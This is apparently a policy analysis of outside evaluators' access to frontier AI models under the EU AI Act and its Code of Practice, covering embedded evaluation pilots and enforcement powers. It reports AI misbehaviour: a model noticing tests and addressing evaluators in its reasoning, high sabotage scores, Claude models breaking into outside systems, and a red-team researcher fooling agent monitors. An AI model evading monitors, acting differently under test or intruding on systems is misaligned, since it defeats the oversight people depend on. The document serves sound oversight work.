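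This coverage could also change, because the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, with the first review due by July 2027. The Commission will invite signatories to sign any revised text, so existing signatures won't carry over automatically. A developer that regrets its commitment to outside evaluation could then decline to sign without withdrawing from the current Code, and Meta would have another chance to join.

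## How have the signatories carried out the commitments?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had outsiders assess their models in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies, with access to information that Appendix 3.4 of the Code doesn't mention. It is much harder to tell whether any signatory has met Appendix 3.5 for every risk, because the reports that would show this go to the AI Office.

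### What signatories have to publish

Signatories commit under Measure 10.2 of the Code to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary of a Model Report has to include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment results. It can leave out who the outside evaluators were, what access they had and how long they had it.

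Most of the public evidence therefore comes from evaluators' own reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model. This evidence favours companies whose evaluators publish a lot. A signatory might appear to have done nothing if it hired an excellent biology team under a strict confidentiality agreement. One well-publicised test for deception might make another signatory appear diligent, even if nobody outside the company had tested its model for cyberattack risks.

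### OpenAI's Framework and its practice

OpenAI promises little about outside evaluators in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It "may" ask them to evaluate a model, to stress-test the safeguards of a model approaching a new risk tier, or to advise its internal Safety Advisory Group on whether a planned release is safe. Outside results can still affect OpenAI's judgment of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, because it considers other evidence alongside its own set of scalable tests, including "resource-intensive third party evaluations".

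The word "may" could matter in practice. If a new model passed OpenAI's own tests for biological risk but scored higher than any model that could serve as a safe reference, Appendix 3.5 would require OpenAI to arrange an outside evaluation unless its search for evaluators failed. Under the wording of its public Framework, OpenAI could skip that evaluation without breaking a promise. This doesn't mean that it would. "May" could simply reflect the Code's exemptions, and OpenAI has a reason to keep the wording general because it uses the same document to comply with a Californian law.

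OpenAI says it will assess the Framework at least once every 12 months and write a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the Code. It also promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders would notice if the wording changed from "may" to "will".

OpenAI has done more than this wording requires. Since GPT-4, it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). For GPT-5, released in August 2025, outside teams tested long autonomous tasks, scheming, attempts to escape oversight, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. These areas correspond to three of the Code's four specified risks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is not on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI gave the areas only as examples.

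In 2026, METR (2026) and SecureBio both published their pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research lists an assessment of GPT-6 Astra dated 3 September.

### The other signatories

Many of the Code's measures were already familiar to developers when it appeared. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the measures drafted for the Code with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. The paper did not assess compliance, and a company can describe a practice in terms as loose as OpenAI's "may".

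METR's work with Anthropic gives a better idea of how much access an outside evaluator could get in 2025. To review Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks, published that October, METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of a review by one of Anthropic's internal teams and sample data from alignment tests of Claude 4. It also saw the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 didn't cross one of the company's autonomy thresholds. METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions that the company's argument depended on, but it couldn't publish the answers.

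A similar exercise followed in early 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. Appendix 3.4 has no equivalent, because it covers information about the model and not the company's internal reasoning.

Anthropic's models also go through more conventional tests. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and Anthropic names two other evaluators, Accenture and SecureBio, the latter of which specializes in biological risk.

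For Google, the most informative recent example is Apollo Research's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026. Apollo tested whether the model acted covertly or deceived strategically without being given a goal, whether it could sabotage AI research, and how easily its chain-of-thought could be monitored. Argon misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. When the model was asked whether it was in an evaluation, its answer included a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo could evidently read at least part of the model's reasoning. Without that access, the lower rate of misbehaviour would have looked more reassuring than it was.

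Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of sabotage ability and beat the human baselines. Because a near-maximum score can't show how much further a model's abilities extend, Apollo became less confident that it knew the upper limit of Argon's abilities, and more days with the same tests would not have helped.

| Signatory | Outside evaluation in 2026 | What the evaluators published |
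|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | METR and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol; Apollo Research assessed GPT-6 Astra | Reports from METR and SecureBio, and an entry in Apollo's list |
| Anthropic | METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and reviewed the company's risk reports | METR's evaluation and reviews |
| Google | Apollo Research assessed Gemini 4 Argon; METR tested an internal model early in the year | Apollo's key findings, and METR's joint report on four companies |

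There is less evidence about the other four signatories at or near the frontier. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it doesn't name Microsoft, Mistral or xAI. Those three may have used other evaluators, and some of their models may be exempt or below the threshold, so their absence is weak evidence about compliance. METR tests several signatories and also provides technical assistance to the AI Office, which supervises them.

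### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model shortly before release isn't enough.

- A developer may use a model internally long before it goes on sale. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor during that time.
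- Many risks depend on the company as well as the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, as Argon did, and may behave differently in them.

These reasons apply mainly to the risk of losing control of a model. To find out whether a model can help someone grow a virus, an evaluator needs biologists and a helpful-only version of the model much more than it needs to work at the company's offices.

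METR had already tried an approach less focused on models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally, as well as the models themselves. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

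In September, leaders of frontier AI companies called for slowing AI development and described embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI then began embedding evaluators on rather different terms.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and compared the team's role to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

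Anthropic also said that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition goes slightly further than the Code's definition of independence.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Unlike a published benchmark, an embedded evaluation is difficult to repeat, because a second team can't check what METR learned from internal logs unless Anthropic also gives it access.

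### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

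| Arrangement | Scope | People and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Risk assessments across the company | Six METR staff | METR publishes without a veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Whether models undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months | Two reports, with redactions on request |
| OpenAI with METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitors | Two assessments intended | Subject to OpenAI's rules on redaction and delay |
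| OpenAI with Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Interpretability researchers | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model.)

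*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's access as "scoped". The four-month pilot lasted about 85 business days, compared with the 20 that the Code gives as an example. Under the publication terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

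Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if it confirmed the fact independently, such as from logs, or if OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but engineers may speak less openly if their remarks lead to a formal request.

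OpenAI can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before the findings appear. A delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding about how OpenAI trained a model, which gives an attacker little to use. The Code's normal limit of 30 business days may not apply to these reports.

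Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chain-of-thought, transcripts from training and selected internal tests. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for the work. It must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

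The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. If it found that an internal model deceived its testers and the released models didn't, it could publish only the reassuring result about the released models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with influence over OpenAI would see them. Transluce may also state publicly that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, which would at least warn readers.

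Goodfire's role is the furthest from independent evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to improve its models. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but OpenAI would have trouble counting it as an outside evaluation under Appendix 3.5 without showing that Goodfire reaches its conclusions independently.

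Critics say that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than "employee level" access. This criticism is convincing because Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, the agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration. Mowshowitz considers that plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The access could still improve, as Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

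### What deeper access has shown

Preparing a complete set of records for METR led Anthropic to find a serious incident before the evaluators had analysed anything. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had found the three break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the scan had missed, containing a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no further case of similar severity.

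Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. METR reported that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that this kind of attack would be very hard for current models because Anthropic can monitor their reasoning. Questioning a model through an API would not have revealed the weakness or why it was less serious than it seemed.

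METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is a more limited example of deeper access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses this argument. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and didn't have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month.

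Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but their main reason was different. They thought the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low won't apply to future models that are capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

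The internal version contained examples, withheld from the public, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that one safeguard in particular, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

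The private and public versions of the report differed in emphasis here too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described a significant speed-up of Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which is only 1.5 per cent below two, a difference much too small to justify "not yet".

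The public saw little of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the important evidence that they could and couldn't discuss.

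Evaluators gained stronger formal rights but could publish less of their evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In November, METR could openly describe the effect of the redactions, but Anthropic removed far more than it had in March, when METR counted only five redactions in Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged that revealing those five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding. The deeper an evaluator looks into a company's research, the more of the evidence is likely to be a trade secret, so heavier redaction may be a normal result of deeper access. Heavier redaction also makes it more important that the AI Office can read the full version.

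### Do these arrangements satisfy the Code?

Embedded evaluation can go beyond the Code, but it doesn't replace the outside evaluation that Appendix 3.5 requires for each systemic risk. The OpenAI pilots concentrate on alignment and monitoring, which means they mainly address loss of control. Even with an excellent report from Apollo, OpenAI would need outside evaluators for biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, unless an exemption applied.

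The pilot's timing may not fit Appendix 3.5 either, because the appendix concerns a particular model that a developer is about to place on the market. If OpenAI released a new model in January 2027 while Transluce was still assessing the company's tests on older ones, the pilot would provide no outside evaluation of the new model. METR's alignment assessment comes closer to what the appendix requires, because it covers checkpoints from a specific training run. If OpenAI placed a model from that run on the market, it could reasonably count METR's work towards its duty on loss of control.

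The pilots offer access to the company that the Code doesn't list, namely source code, internal transcripts and conversations with researchers. But Transluce's published terms don't mention access to a helpful-only version of the model or to gradients. Evaluators don't need these to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but they probably would need them to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

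The arrangements do even less for access after release. Measure 3.5 lets evaluators apply, but the developers chose the evaluators in these arrangements privately, so a university group that OpenAI or Anthropic hasn't invited still can't get access.

Both companies use conventional outside evaluators alongside the pilots, and nothing shows that either has told the AI Office that an embedded team is enough, so on this evidence it would be unfair to call the pilots a way around the Code. The greater risk is that the AI Office may not receive the full findings. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and confidentiality terms could keep them out of the Model Report. OpenAI could remove this risk by letting evaluators send the unredacted version to the AI Office.

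### The AI Office's workshop

The AI Office has started to consider how embedded evaluation should work. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission invited experts to apply for an online workshop in January 2027. Applicants must propose an approach to embedded evaluation, and the AI Office will use the proposals to choose participants and prepare a document for discussion.

The AI Office's questions closely match the problems with the autumn's agreements. It asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, deployment logs and incident records, and whether developers should tell them in advance about new training methods. It asks how evaluators could widen the scope of an assessment once it has begun, and how to resolve disputes about this. It asks when a developer may redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should indicate if redactions affect the conclusions.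 It also asks which systemic risks embedded evaluation is best suited to assess, and which it would probably fail to assess adequately.

The call cites a white paper by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, as an example of embedded evaluation. It also cites Apollo Research's principles and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which sets out minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. Apollo proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

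OpenAI's pilot with Apollo uses this design. One of its four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt in the logs would disprove this claim. Verifying it is harder because the result depends on how well the search detects attempts. If there had been three attempts and the search had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each, it would miss all three with probability $0.5^3 = 12.5$ per cent. An evaluator therefore has to measure how well the search works, for instance by planting imitation attempts in the logs, before treating a failure to find any real ones as meaningful evidence. This requires access to the company's monitoring that only an embedded team is likely to get.

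The workshop could affect signatories even if nobody amends the Code. Appendix 3.2 already requires evaluation techniques that are at least state of the art, and the AI Office says it wants expert opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations". If the Office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for loss of control, a signatory that offered only a short test of the final model would find it harder to show that it had followed the Code. The Office will have little experience to draw on in January. Transluce's six weeks end around the middle of that month, and its report will probably appear later.

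## What can the AI Office do when access is refused or too thin?

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, run its own tests on the model, request safeguards and, in the worst case, have the model recalled. It can also fine the developer, but only for breaching the AI Act. A signatory that gives its outside evaluator poor access breaks the Code, but to fine it, the AI Office must show that it also broke the Act.

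Suppose a signatory releases a model that is more capable than all of its earlier models, so no exemption applies. An outside evaluator had five business days to test the model for biological risk through the ordinary interface. The model refused to answer most of the questions, and the evaluator found no serious danger in the few answers it got.

The AI Office would learn about the five days from the Model Report, possibly three weeks after release. It would probably start with a "technical compliance dialogue", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. A dialogue could also be the quickest remedy, because the developer might offer the evaluator four more weeks and a helpful-only version of the model.

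### Asking for documents

If the developer offers nothing, the Commission can make a formal request. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the documentation that developers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information necessary to assess whether they comply with the Act. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In this case, the Commission could usefully ask for:

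- the contract with the evaluator, and any messages in which the evaluator asked for more access;
- the model versions, time and staff that the developer's own biology team had;
- the results of that team's tests;
- the reasons for withholding a helpful-only version, and who approved the decision.

Article 91 applies to developers, not evaluators, so the AI Office can invite the evaluator to talk but can't compel it to. If a confidentiality agreement keeps the evaluator silent, the AI Office can request the same facts from the developer. A developer that ignores a request may receive a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

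### Testing the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The power to investigate risks matters even if the developer answers every question honestly, because the AI Office would then know how thin the testing was but not whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

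The AI Office can get far deeper access than the evaluator had. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, allows the European Commission to request the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything else that the developer's employees can use. The developer must ensure that no technical limits materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't record the test questions.

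The AI Office could therefore request a helpful-only version of the model, or obtain the weights and remove the refusals through further training. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If API access to a helpful-only version would be enough to meet them, the Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, select people from a standing list after an open call, or hire a contractor. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert's appointment.

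This test of independence is stricter than the Code's. Evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research know the most about testing frontier models because they work with the companies that build them, but a developer could cite that work to object that they are not independent.

### Did the developer break the Act?

The Commission would have to judge whether the developer's testing as a whole met the state-of-the-art standard in Article 55(1)(a), and the outsider's five days are only part of that testing. The result depends on what else the developer did:

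- If its own biologists spent six weeks on a helpful-only version, fine-tuned it and documented their work, the developer probably complied with Article 55 even though it broke Appendix 3.5 of the Code.
- If its own team also tested only the version that refuses, nobody knows what the model can do for someone who gets round the refusals. The Commission would have a good case that this evaluation fell short of the state of the art.
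- If the internal tests looked thorough but the AI Office finds a dangerous skill that they missed, the case is harder. Even a state-of-the-art test can miss something, so the Commission would have to show a fault in the method, for instance that experts now consider replication by a second team essential.

Breaking the Code still weakens the developer's position, because the developer can no longer cite the Code to show that its biological testing was adequate. It must defend its internal tests on their own merits, much as a non-signatory would. But to impose a fine, the Commission must establish that the developer breached Article 55.

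### Did five days break the Code?

The developer might also deny that it broke the Code, since Appendix 3.5 requires only "adequate" access and time. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) gives some guidance on how to interpret such words, but it examines a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the text, then its context and related law, and then its purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that lawyers should read a provision in a way that gives it practical effect. These are the usual methods for interpreting EU legislation, although the Code is voluntary.

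Five days could be "adequate" for some tests, since the word's ordinary meaning doesn't specify a number of days and the Code gives 20 business days only as an example.

The context is less favourable to the developer. Under Appendix 3.2, the test should have drawn out at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could, including those who can get past its refusals. It would also be odd for the developer to withhold a helpful-only version while the findings could still affect the release, then provide it afterwards under Measure 3.5.

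The safety chapter is meant to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a test in which the model refuses most questions helps little with either. Proportionality might justify five days of access for a minor update, but hardly for the developer's most capable model. If this access counted as adequate, the commitment would have almost no practical effect. The AI Office would therefore have a strong case that the developer broke the Code.

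The Commitment 8 study is also relevant to the request to name whoever approved the decision. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory's Framework to describe who owns each risk, who oversees it and who provides assurance. If nobody in the company can say who decided on five days, the developer may have broken Commitment 8 too.

Lawyers have little else to rely on so far. The first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models launched only in April 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

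### What the Commission could order

The Act doesn't clearly allow the most obvious remedy, an order to give the evaluator four more weeks. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but that clause doesn't mention Article 55.

The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. For example, it could request stronger safeguards if the AI Office's test showed that the model could help someone make a pathogen. A poor original evaluation would not be enough by itself.

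Finally, it may restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The article's only condition is the general one that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A recall would probably be disproportionate if the only problem was that an external evaluator had too little time. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it provisionally finds that the developer broke the Act.

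A negotiated solution is more promising. During a structured dialogue, the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. For example, the developer could promise to block advanced biology requests until an outside team has tested a helpful-only version of the model. This would make the outside evaluation part of a safeguard, which fits the wording of Article 93 better than a promise of more access alone.

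### The fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all four grounds for a fine, although Christoph gives a lower one for refusing information or access.

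| What the developer did | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|
| Gave its evaluator thin access | Its evaluation as a whole breached Article 55 |
| Ignored an Article 91 request or gave a misleading answer | The failure to answer properly |
| Refused the Commission access under Article 92 | The refusal |
| Ignored a measure requested under Article 93 | The failure to carry it out |

The Commission can punish a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing the AI Office access is much easier to punish than refusing an outside evaluator, because the Commission doesn't need to prove anything about the state of the art. A developer under investigation for giving its evaluator only five days would therefore be unwise to obstruct the AI Office.

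The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take into account commitments made in codes of practice, though Article 101 doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that kept most of its commitments could reasonably ask for a reduction, but that argument is weaker for the commitment it broke. Having signed the code also makes it harder for the signatory to deny that it knew what good testing involves, which could help prove negligence.

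Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must normally act within five years of the end of the breach. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Enforcement so far

None of these penalties was available until the grace period ended on 2 August 2026. In a text reprinted by EUbusiness, the Commission promised to work closely with developers during that first year, particularly with those that followed the Code. It received information from them and held compliance dialogues.

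The Commission probably couldn't fine a developer for a breach that ended during the grace period, since EU law generally doesn't apply penalties retroactively. But if a developer released a poorly tested model in May 2026 and was still selling it in September, the Commission could argue that the breach continued after its powers began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies. In a Euractiv interview about the requests published two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. It also asked about model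 security and how developers monitored the use of their models after release.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission hadn't sent this request to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. That figure doesn't show how many had to answer questions about outside evaluators, because Euractiv gives a similar number for separate requests about copyright.

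OpenAI and Anthropic were named in October as recipients of information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office wrote to both companies after their models broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen again listed external evaluation among the subjects of the requests, so these may be the August requests. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

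On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But these accounts, the latest from 2 December, describe no enforcement steps beyond requests for information. They mention no completed evaluation under Article 92, no order and no fine.

A fine may take a while. The closest precedent Christoph offers is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the Act's main duties for very large platforms took effect, but none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

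### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Forkast reports that new posts bring the whole office to about 165. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone, and Christoph cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

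The AI Office can investigate a few suspicious cases in depth, but it can't replace the outside evaluators that developers are supposed to hire. If four of the unit's 40 people spent 20 business days on the biological test in the invented case, they would use 80 person-days, about 1 per cent of the roughly 8,800 the unit has in a year. At that rate, repeating the tests of 20 new models for all four specified risks would take 6,400 person-days, almost three quarters of the year, and the same staff also have to read the Model Reports and answer companies' lawyers.

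A lack of expertise may limit the AI Office more than a lack of staff. A unit strong in cybersecurity still needs virologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two staff members moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, and that the institute had started with more than double the AI Office's budget. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also sought outside contractors for technical work, including through a tender for testing AI agents.

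Better reports would reduce the AI Office's work. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ. An official who reads that a model "scored 40 per cent after five days of testing" can't easily tell whether another developer's model would have scored 70 per cent on the same test.

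Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code also leaves developers to decide what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgement calls, and that developers be required to disclose each decision and the principles behind it. The length of an outside evaluation would be a sensible entry. If every developer's figure and reasons could be compared, a five-day test of a major new model would stand out without a formal investigation.

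## Do the commitments work like a legal right of access?

The Code gives outside evaluators no right of access that they could enforce in court, so a developer can usually turn one away without owing it anything. The commitments come closer to a legal duty on the developer to have *someone* test its models, because the AI Act backs them.

### The parts of a right

A statutory right is one that legislation creates. To be useful in practice, it needs a named holder, a defined object, a duty-bearer who can't opt out, a procedure for disputes and a remedy. A tenant's right to get a deposit back usually has all five. The tenant holds the right, its object is a sum of money, the landlord can't opt out of the duty to return it, and a court can hear the dispute and order payment.

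| Part of a right | Pre-market evaluation | Post-market access |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | None; any qualified evaluators will do | "An adequate number" of evaluators, whom the developer selects |
| Defined object | "Adequate" access, information, time and resources | Free access to specified versions and their chain-of-thought |
| Duty-bearer who can't opt out | No; signatories can withdraw | No; signatories can withdraw |
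| Procedure for disputes | None for evaluators | None for evaluators |
| Remedy | None for evaluators | None for evaluators |

The most important difference from a legal right is that no particular evaluator is entitled to access. Under Appendix 3.5, a developer that hires one good biology team has met its commitment on biological risk, even if it ignored ten others that were just as good. Measure 3.5 comes closer to a right because evaluators can apply under published criteria, but no clause entitles a group that meets every criterion to a place.

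The promise not to retaliate is the part of the Code that most resembles a legal right. It protects an identifiable group, the evaluators a developer has admitted, under fairly concrete conditions. But it names no body to which a suspended evaluator could appeal.

### Could a rejected evaluator go to court?

An evaluator with a signed access agreement can sue the developer for breach of contract, but a rejected applicant has no agreement to enforce. Courts would probably treat published selection criteria as an invitation to apply, not a binding offer. Evaluators also can't enforce the Code as a contract, because its commitments are made to a regulator. Some legal systems, including Germany's, make a party liable for negotiating in bad faith. An evaluator that spent €30,000 preparing tests because a developer had falsely assured it of a place might recover that money, but it probably wouldn't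 get access.

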